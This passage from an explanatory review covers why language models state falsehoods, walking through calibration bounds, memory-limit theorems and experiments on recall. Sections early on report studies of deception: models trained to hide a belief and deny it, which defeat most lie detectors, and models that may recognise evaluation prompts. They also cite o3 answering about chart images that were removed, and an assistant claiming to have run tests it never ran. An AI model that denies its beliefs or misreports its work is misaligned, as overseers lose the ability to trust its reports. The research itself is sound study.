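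Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are failures of control, not of knowledge. The weakness of the later components explains the model's answer without supposing any intent to bluff. A person who noticed that a question had no answer and gave one anyway would be bluffing, but a signal that experimenters can read out of a model isn't necessarily a belief that the model acts on. The study covers only unanswerable questions, not the more common case in which a right answer exists and the model gives a wrong one.

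### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can get a question right in one conversation and wrong in the next. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated such errors from ignorance in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each trivia question six times. If a model never gave the right answer, they put its error down to ignorance. If it was right all six times, they asked again with a different prompt.

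The models then got between 4 and 24 per cent of these well-known answers wrong. Error rates were highest when the prompt contained false answers to other questions, but errors also appeared when it only asked for answers that were entirely factual and precise. Under that instruction, Mistral 7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. Adding an instruction to be accurate regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but at most about 3 per cent of those they made because they didn't know it.

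If a harmless change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, some of the contradictions that MASK counts as lies may be honest errors. Such errors probably don't account for most of the contradictions, because the rates in MASK were higher and GPT-4o's later reports mostly agreed with the labels. Still, a fairer estimate of lying would compare each model's answers with those it gives under prompts that change the wording just as much but give it no reason to say anything false.

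In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether its answer was wrong. The probes worked best on the token that carried the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Sometimes they could identify the right answer from the internal activity even though the model usually gave a wrong one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models can hallucinate with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge, so a model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal these errors either.

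Those experiments used small models, but later work suggests that much larger models also store facts they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But when asked in other ways, without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. When a model gives the right answer only occasionally, rewarding that answer can make it the usual one without teaching the model anything new.

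When a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one, that is weaker evidence of lying than it would be in a person. The model may recall the fact only when the question is worded in certain ways, much as people can have a name on the tip of their tongue. To make a case for deception, an investigator has to show that the wrong answer depends on what it would achieve, and not just on how the question was worded.

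### The missing images

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with the images removed. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI presented the result as evidence about honesty as well as accuracy.

A model that answers a question about the label on a chart's vertical axis implies that it has looked at the chart. If it hasn't, it is misreporting its own work, like the coding assistant that claims to have run tests it never ran. Gaps in its training data don't explain that error.

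But the figure only counts answers, so it doesn't show what the model believed. In training, questions about a chart almost always come with a chart, and a question about the vertical axis implies that there is one. A model could therefore produce a likely label without registering that the image was missing. Even if it did register this, the signal might be too weak to stop it from answering, as with the unanswerable questions that Nguyen and colleagues used.

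An experimenter could narrow down the explanations by deleting the image and asking the model whether one is attached. If the model wrongly said yes, its answer about the axis would look like an honest error. If it reliably said no, ignorance would be ruled out, but the model might still have failed to control its answer. It would be stronger evidence of deception if the model invented labels when the user seemed unable to check, but admitted the image was missing when the user seemed likely to notice. The rate of 86.7 per cent shows that o3's answers were a poor guide to whether it had seen an image, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

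### What the tests take for granted

Asking twice works only if the model treats both situations as real. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that it does. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the president that all was well. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, so the model may have been playing a role rather than trying to deceive anyone.

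Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly judged them implausible. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher, a guess it seldom made about prompts from real applications. The question may have prompted the suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the model recognized the test while taking it. But a model that did recognize it might behave better or worse when it wasn't being tested.

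A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept saying so under most questioning. After MASK prompts, by contrast, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. The researchers infer that the Qwen prompt had changed the model's belief about its own identity. If so, a model might call itself Gemini in one conversation and Qwen in another and be sincere both times, though a test that simply compared the two answers would record a lie.

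Reading the model's internal activity doesn't remove these difficulties. Orgad and colleagues' probes worked across tasks that needed similar skills but not across tasks that needed different ones, which suggests that the probes had not found a general marker of truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors more severely in *Did you lie?*, training 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One set of models treated the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, a model from this set wrote "contente", the feminine form, but when asked directly, it claimed to have no information about the user's gender.

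Cooney and colleagues scored each detector by averaging the shares of lies and honest answers it correctly identified, so guessing would score 0.5. On models told to lie, three detectors based on internal activity or token probabilities had typical scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, their scores fell to 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

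That selection was hard to avoid. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they already know the model is lying, and finding those examples requires detecting lies. Cooney and colleagues could establish what their models believed because the models wrote it down. A model that deceived without leaving such a record might evade both the detectors and the researchers choosing the test examples.

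## Why does a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

Language models give many false answers because the relevant fact wasn't in their training text. If no page in DeepSeek-V3's training data gave Adam Kalai's birthday, correcting every mistake in those pages would not have supplied it. But a model missing a fact could still avoid error by abstaining. Researchers have used mathematics to try to explain why a model guesses instead after pretraining alone, and how often its guesses will be wrong.

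### Estimating what the text left out

Statisticians can estimate how likely the next piece of text is to contain a fact that a body of text omits, even though nobody can list the omitted facts. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. By Turing's estimate, the next butterfly has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a species not yet in the collection. If you remove one of the 100 butterflies at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its species is missing from the other 99, because 20 of the butterflies are the only ones of their species. The next catch should be new to the collection about as often.

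The chance that the next observation is new is called the missing mass. The naturalist can't tell from this probability how many species remain unseen. The same estimate works for facts in documents, whatever their distribution, and gets more precise as the sample grows. For 100 million observations, Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee in their supplement that the estimate is within 0.0006 of the true value with at least 99 per cent probability.

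### Why a good predictor makes things up

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) connected the missing mass to language models. One of their examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People post many such sentences, but most of these lunches appear in only one post, and no rule lets a reader infer the unreported ones. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same predictions to write whole sentences will report lunches that nobody ate.

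The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Each training document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary and plausible piece of information, and every factoid in the training data is true. Among factoids that don't appear in the data, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the data indicates that any one of them is more likely to be true than another.

They also define calibration by meaning instead of by token. A model is calibrated in this sense if the factoids it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability on average. Calibration on tokens would not be enough for their argument. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were calibrated word by word but rarely hallucinated, because they mostly produced gibberish.

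Suppose that 20 per cent of new posts about lunch describe lunches absent from the training data. A model that predicts such posts well must assign about 20 per cent of its probability to unseen lunches. The training data doesn't show which of these took place, so the model spreads the 20 per cent over an enormous number of possible lunches, nearly all of which never happened. When the model generates text from these probabilities, about a fifth of its lunch reports will be false.

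Kalai and Vempala's simplest formula, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the singleton rate is the fraction of them that state a fact found in no other document. Kalai and Vempala call such facts "monofacts". They also prove that the bound cannot be much higher in general, by describing a program that is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. The program memorises the training facts and, with a probability equal to the singleton rate, states a random unseen factoid instead.

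The formula works well for lunches, where the false combinations of person, food, place and day are practically endless, but it is of little use for birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, and the formula is uninformative unless the singleton rate is higher than that. It also leaves out prompts and the option to answer "I don't know", which both matter a lot for a chatbot.

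### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues fill these gaps by starting from an easier task, in which a program looks at a plausible text and decides whether it is valid. They prove that avoiding errors when generating text is, roughly speaking, at least as hard as this. Any language model can serve as such a classifier, because it gives every text a probability, and a simple rule can label the text valid if that probability exceeds a threshold. If the resulting classifier is bad, the model must also generate errors:

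err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings.

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from, and it gives errors no probability at all. p̂ is the model's own distribution.
- err is the model's error rate, which is the total probability that p̂ gives to the texts in E.
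- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of its test items come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier labels a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. Add up the probability that p̂ gives to all the texts above the threshold, do the same with p, and δ is the difference between the two totals, ignoring its sign.

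The proof considers two ways the classifier can go wrong, one of which is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Every accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

It may also reject a valid text. Suppose a share P of real text falls at or below the threshold. Since real text makes up half the test, these rejections add P/2 to err_iiv and so P to 2·err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model must assign at least P − δ of its probability to texts in this low range. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

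The lower bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the only plausible texts are statements of the birthdays of 1,000 people, with 365 possible dates each, and a model that knows none of the birthdays gives every statement the same probability, 1/365,000. That is below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects every statement and gets half the test wrong. No statement lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or about 0.9973. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is the same to four decimal places.

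A different model might repeat one true birthday forever. It would never err, and this is consistent with the theorem because δ would be 0.999. The model would put all its probability on a sentence that makes up a thousandth of real text, so it would avoid errors by predicting real text very poorly.

Pretraining pushes a model away from that solution. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 50 per cent of real text but the model gives them 60 per cent of its probability. Scaling those probabilities down would then lower the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the magnitude of the penalty's slope under this kind of rescaling. If the model is flexible enough to rescale in this way, and training has reached a point where no small adjustment lowers the penalty, δ should be close to zero.

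The theorem also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which would be the same if the sentence started with "He". It therefore can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind", and if both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More true text would not help, because the model would still use only two words of context. By contrast, a good model can easily separate correct spellings from incorrect ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect many spelling errors.

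### A lower bound for birthdays

For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can put a number on err_iiv. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list and independent of the answers to other questions. The training text responds to a question either with that answer or with "I don't know", and both count as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is now the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99 per cent probability:

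err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

If the training data never gives a person's birthday, the finished model would be the same whatever that birthday was, so the proof can treat the date as drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for this person. It then rejects the true date with probability (365 − k)/365, and on average it accepts a fraction k/365 of the false ones. True and false dates each make up half the test, so the expected error rate for people missing from the data is half the sum of these fractions, which is one half for any k. The factor of 2 in the earlier theorem cancels this half, leaving the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

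Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration. The formula gives:

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

So a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 18 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that memorises the answers in the data, abstains as often as the data does and otherwise picks a random date. They prove that this program is perfectly calibrated, and in this example its error rate is at most about 20.1 per cent. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between these two figures.

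With less data the lower bound soon becomes useless, as the next table shows for the same singleton rate.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

An error rate can't be negative, so with 10,000 examples the theorem gives no information. The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. This doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer mistakes. The term with √N allows for chance, since the singleton rate may misestimate the missing mass and a model may happen to guess well. In the supplement, the term first appears as 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the probability that the bound fails. Setting γ to 0.01 and rounding up gives the constant 35. This allowance is generous. At 10,000 examples, Kalai and Vempala's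 older formula subtracts only 0.07 for chance, though its other terms subtract far more in the birthday example.

The singleton rate is the share of training examples, rather than people, that give the birthday of a person who appears only once. Suppose that 80 of 100 training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 give the birthdays of 20 other people. Twenty of the 21 people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 0.20. The error rate likewise applies to questions asked in the same proportions as in the training data, so a user who asks only about obscure people will see an error rate well above 18 per cent.

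Adding many "I don't know" responses to the training text would not eliminate these errors. The theorem already allows for such responses. If "I don't know" is the response to 30 per cent of the birthday questions in the text, a calibrated model will give that response about 30 per cent of the time for people it has never encountered, and will guess the rest of the time. It has learned how often writers abstain, but not to abstain whenever its own data lacks the answer.

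### What the theorem takes for granted

Assuming error-free data does not weaken the argument, because real training text contains mistakes and a model that learns from them should do worse. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training data consists of example dialogues on the same mix of questions that users ask. They admit that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption fails.

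The assumption that the facts have no pattern matters more. Kalai and Vempala point out that some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model that learned this could correctly report a lunch it had never read about. In arithmetic, the extreme case, a model that has learned the rule can safely state that 17 is less than 124,398, even if nobody has ever written it. Kalai and Vempala also concede that real documents, which contain many connected facts, might allow lower error rates than their idealised ones. The theorem also gives little reason to expect invented books and articles, since real titles usually appear in many places. Models have invented them anyway, so errors about facts that the training data does contain need a separate explanation.

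The last assumption, calibration, holds for many base models but often not for the assistants people use. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. On four sets of questions, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Models with post-training were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

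Their explanation resembles the argument about δ. If a base model is 70 per cent confident on questions it gets right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the training penalty. But to make that correction, the model must in effect be able to predict its answer before writing any of it. This is easy when the answer is "Paris" but hard when it depends on a long calculation the model hasn't written yet.

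*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also concludes that instruction tuning and training on human preferences damage calibration even when they improve accuracy. It cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

The lower bound on errors disappears when a model is no longer calibrated. If δ is 0.2 in the birthday example, the bound drops from 0.18 to below zero. A model with post-training can therefore have an error rate below the singleton rate. But miscalibration alone doesn't reduce errors. A model that names the same wrong birthday every time, with complete confidence, is badly calibrated and always wrong. Whether post-training reduces errors depends on what developers reward, including how they score guesses. Since the bound applies only to calibrated models,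 it doesn't by itself prove that errors are inevitable.

### Giving up calibration

If miscalibration can either help or harm, it is useful to know which kind helps. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler property, the innovation rate, which is the total probability a model gives to statements outside its training data.

The first half of their result is that a model trained only on true statements must innovate to hallucinate, because a false statement can't come from its training data. The second half is that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. They prove this under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Most unseen statements are then false, so a model that spreads its probability over many of them puts most of it on falsehoods, and a model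 that concentrates its probability on a single one has almost certainly picked a falsehood.

Suppose there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every fact. If the model innovates at all, its hallucination rate is above zero with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. If its innovation rate is 10 per cent, its hallucination rate is at least 9.8 per cent with a probability of at least 95 per cent. These results don't depend on calibration, and they depend on the amount of training data only through its effect on which statements remain unseen. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer guaranteed any hallucination once the body of text was large enough, which left open the possibility that more data alone would eliminate hallucinations.

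Miscalibration reduces hallucination only when it makes a model say fewer new things. It doesn't help if the model still makes up details, such as what someone ate for lunch, at the same rate. A model can avoid hallucination altogether if it repeats what it has read or abstains in a form that its training data contains.

This result relies on an odd definition of a fact as anything that could have appeared in the source of the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. But an assistant can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, so it can say something new without making a mistake. The result is convincing for facts such as someone's birthday or what they had for lunch, but it doesn't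 show that a model has to stop saying new things to be reliable.

Das and Srivastava's main experiment doesn't test this weak point very hard. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They labelled about 900 of the generated texts by whether each could be a review, and put the same question to four language models. For every judge, the share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text can pass this test and still be false about the restaurant or telephone it describes, so the experiment measures coherence more than truth.

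### Experiments with facts seen once

Commercial developers rarely release their training data, so outside researchers can't count the singletons in it and compare that count with a chatbot's errors. Instead, they have trained models on data whose singleton rate they control.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. The training data were facts about films, each naming an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent in a nearly straight line. This is half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest. But miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it, so the result is compatible with the bound.

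They then fine-tuned four language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5 and 99.8 per cent. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. These models are small by current standards, but they generate ordinary sentences, so this is a better test than the one using lists of film facts.

In the more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened calibration. With a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucinations by roughly 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In their explanation, the repeated facts draw probability away from uncertain statements, where true and false are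 hard to tell apart. In Das and Srivastava's terms, the model was probably innovating less.

It's too early to recommend this method. The GPT-2 models improved by only 8 to 10 per cent, and only when the repetition came at the start of training. When it came at the end, they hallucinated more. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts where they don't belong. They suspect that repeating the singletons instead of a random selection would work better, but they didn't test this.

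*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that unseen facts have no pattern, using larger and newer models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b. In one task, a model receives a set of chemical elements, desired properties and a description of a crystal structure, and has to propose the exact formula of a material. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. A singleton here was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example.

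The models found more of the new materials when the training data contained more singletons. The same was true in a second task, in which the models proposed changes to DNA sequences, and when the researchers fixed the variety of the materials data by using 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements each time. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on materials from the 2024 database that they had kept out of training, it produced more correct and more incorrect new formulas as the singleton rate rose.

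If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, hardly any of these discoveries could have happened. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations then depends on how many of the statements the model proposes from the frontier are true. If half are true, it makes one discovery for every hallucination, and if 80 per cent are true, it makes four. Chemistry has such a frontier because elements combine according to rules, but birthdays don't have one, so the older, more pessimistic calculation still applies to them.

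The same experiments support calibration's role in the theory. When Uzunoglu and colleagues ran the second stage of training three or five times over the same data, the repetition did not change the singleton rate, but calibration error now increased with that rate and discoveries no longer did. However, a combination of elements is not a fact, and several materials can share the same combination, so these experiments test a looser relation than the theorem's.

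Finished commercial models provide much weaker evidence for the theory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching medical phrases to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. The models invented codes more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.04, so a concept's frequency accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation.

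This is only an indirect test of the singleton theorem, which makes no firm prediction here because the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries rather than the models' training data, and the models had been through post-training. A correlation can also miss a nonlinear relationship, such as a sharp rise in errors among only the rarest concepts. Still, if missing facts were the main cause of these errors, we would expect common concepts to be much less prone to error than rare ones, and by this measure they were hardly less prone.

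## Why do models get facts wrong that were in their training data?

An article's title usually appears on its author's web page, on the publisher's site and in the reference lists of later work, so the singleton bound of Kalai and colleagues doesn't explain why models have long been notorious for inventing references. Some invented references have reached courts and journals.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for papers on a way of sorting customers by their buying habits, produced "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. No such paper exists, but the journal GPT-4.1 named is real, Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, and "RFM and CLV" opens the title of a real paper by three other people.

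Niimi then checked by hand 100 computer science references that the same model had generated, and 81 matched a real paper at least in part. The more citations a paper had, the closer the model's version was to the true record, and above about 1,000 citations it was nearly word for word. This was a small test of one model, and the prompt required five papers per topic with no explanation, which encouraged guessing.

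A much larger audit supports the same conclusion. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared 69,557 references from ten models with three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent of references failed a strict match, and between 9.3 and 23.8 per cent failed a looser one. Only 6 per cent of the strict failures resembled no publication in the databases, so most were probably real papers with some details wrong. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for classic work, which other texts have had more time to mention. Models seem to sometimes retain only part of a fact from their training data.

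### Storing facts in too little memory

Llama 3.1 405B has about one parameter for every 37 tokens of its training text, so it can't store a copy of all that text.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out what errors limited memory should produce. They treat recall as a membership test, in which the model has to judge whether a plausible claim belongs to the set of facts it has stored. They assume that every true fact appears in the training data and that the model can correctly treat any other claim as false, so none of its errors come from facts it never saw. They also assume that the facts follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them.

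A standard tool for such tests is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. It starts as a row of zeros. To store an item, the program runs it through several scrambling formulas, each of which picks a position in the row, and writes a 1 at each of those positions. To check an item, the program looks up its positions and accepts it if they all hold a 1. A stored item always passes, but a new item also passes if other items have already put 1s at all its positions. Programmers accept these errors because the filter takes up much less space than a full list.

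Guo and Li's theorem covers any system that does this job, including a neural network. The system gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on false claims. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the memory required per fact is at least

KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) × log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)) bits

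where the sum runs over the possible scores x. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A system that stored nothing would score facts and falsehoods alike, and the divergence would be zero. Pulling the two distributions apart takes memory. Guo and Li also prove that some systems come as close as one likes to this minimum.

Suppose a filter accepts every fact and a share ε of false claims. Facts always score 1, and false claims score 1 with probability ε, so the formula reduces to log₂(1/ε). Accepting 1 per cent of false claims takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per fact. For each birthday, 364 other dates are wrong, so this filter would accept about 3.6 wrong dates for every right one. Reducing that to 0.01 wrong dates requires an ε of 0.01/364, which takes about 15 bits per fact.

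Forgetting some facts helps only a little. With the same 6.6 bits per fact, a filter that rejects 10 per cent of true claims can at best cut the share of false claims it accepts from 1 per cent to 0.42 per cent. It would still accept about 1.5 wrong dates for each stored birthday.

These figures assume that users may ask about a vast number of people whose birthdays the filter never stored, and that the filter treats each pairing of a person and a date as a separate claim. A program that already had a record of whose birthdays it held could store each date in log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. But that record also takes memory. If the program holds birthdays for one in every thousand people, the record adds about 11.4 bits per birthday.

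### Why a model can be sure of a falsehood

Guo and Li prove that, under a logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining, the best strategy for a model short of memory is to give every fact the same score and each false claim either that score or zero. A model that was vaguely unsure about everything would waste memory.

To see why, suppose a false claim scores 0.5 and no fact does. The score alone is then enough to distinguish the claim from the stored facts, so the model could lower the score to zero and reduce its penalty without using more memory. Only false claims that the model can't distinguish from facts are worth scoring above zero, and they get the same score as the facts. With 6.6 bits per fact, these make up 1 per cent of false claims, and a cut-off that removes them also removes every fact.

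The shared score depends on how training weights facts and false claims. If the two carry equal weight overall, the best shared score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If each of the 364 false dates counts as much as the true one, it is 1/(1 + 3.64), or about 0.22. The second weighting would not help the model separate facts from errors, but users could at least tell from the low score that a claim might be false. The theorem therefore better explains why a model confuses facts with errors than why it sounds certain.

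Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Most false strings scored near zero, but a noticeable group scored as high as the real ones. The networks used about 12 per cent more memory than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Giving facts more weight in training improved recall but sharply increased false acceptances. When facts had little weight, the scores spread out more than the theory predicted.

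A second experiment added a small set of trainable parameters to Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, and taught it 10,000 13-digit numbers. Some runs used random numbers. Others used the ISBNs of real books, mixed with fakes that had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. All twelve runs came within 14 to 22 per cent of the minimum, and the real ISBNs fitted the same pattern as the random numbers. Pretraining made the model learn faster, but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per number. According to the formula, a model that stores so little must either forget some facts or accept at least 9 per cent of false ones.

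The networks in these experiments only judged strings that the researchers showed them. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a similar limit for a model that has to produce the answer itself. Suppose there are N questions with K equally likely answers each, and the model has seen the answers to M of them and has B bits of memory. Then:

error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

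Here δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on facts stored with r bits each. The first term covers facts that the model saw but stored badly, and the second covers guesses about facts it never saw. For birthdays, δ reaches zero at 8.5 bits. With only 4 bits per birthday, the model must get about 42 per cent of the birthdays it has seen wrong, even if it needs no storage to identify which ones it has seen. The formula assumes that the model always answers.

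Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by teaching Qwen3-8B invented facts through a small set of added parameters. With the number of added parameters fixed, errors on facts the model had seen rose as the number of facts increased. But a model that uses its memory well need not get worse with more data, because it can store some facts properly and ignore the rest.

### Is memory really that scarce?

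Guo and Li argue that even a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has much less memory for arbitrary details, such as birthdays, than its size suggests. General patterns such as grammar improve predictions far more often than any single fact does, so in their account a model learns those patterns first and has less memory left for details. They cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li with invented biographies, in which a model of about 253 million parameters reached only about 40 per cent accuracy on people who appeared four times in training.

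Evidence from the largest models supports this explanation less. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested. They also compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. As size increased, the share of facts the model had failed to store fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share it had stored but couldn't recall grew, reaching 40 per cent when the model answered without reasoning first.

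Models also store most rare facts but have more trouble recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited pages, against 99.5 per cent from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Recall also depends on the direction of the question. If a page says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model may be better at naming the club than the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74 per cent when it reversed the order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

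These findings are compatible with the memory theorem, because they concern Wikipedia facts, which are fairly prominent, and the theorem is about arbitrary facts. A large model that gets a well-documented event wrong has probably stored it but failed to recall it. The page numbers of a little-cited article are more likely to be missing from its memory.

### Representation errors

Some errors would remain even with unlimited memory, because the model represents the problem in an unsuitable form. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the false statement "There are 3 Ls in SPELL". Anyone who can see the letters can count them, but a language model receives tokens. If "SPELL" arrives as a single token, the model gets one number for the whole word and must have learned the spelling from other text. It can get around this by first writing the word out letter by letter, so that each letter becomes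 a separate token.

Kalai and colleagues put a lower limit on errors of this kind. If every question has exactly one right answer among C options, then:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type can achieve when sorting right answers from wrong ones. For the trigram model's choice between "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2 and opt is 1/2, because the model can do no better than chance. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1/2. Looking further back would solve this, but the data such models need grows exponentially with the number of words they consider.

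A model can also fit the pattern poorly after training, even when models of its type could represent it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may explain invented references, since a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does.

### Falsehoods copied from the training text

A model can also memorize its training text perfectly and still be wrong, because the text was wrong. When sources conflict, the model learns in pretraining how often each version appears. If 30 per cent of the relevant passages give a wrong date, and nothing else in them distinguishes the two versions, a good predictor will produce the wrong date about 30 per cent of the time.

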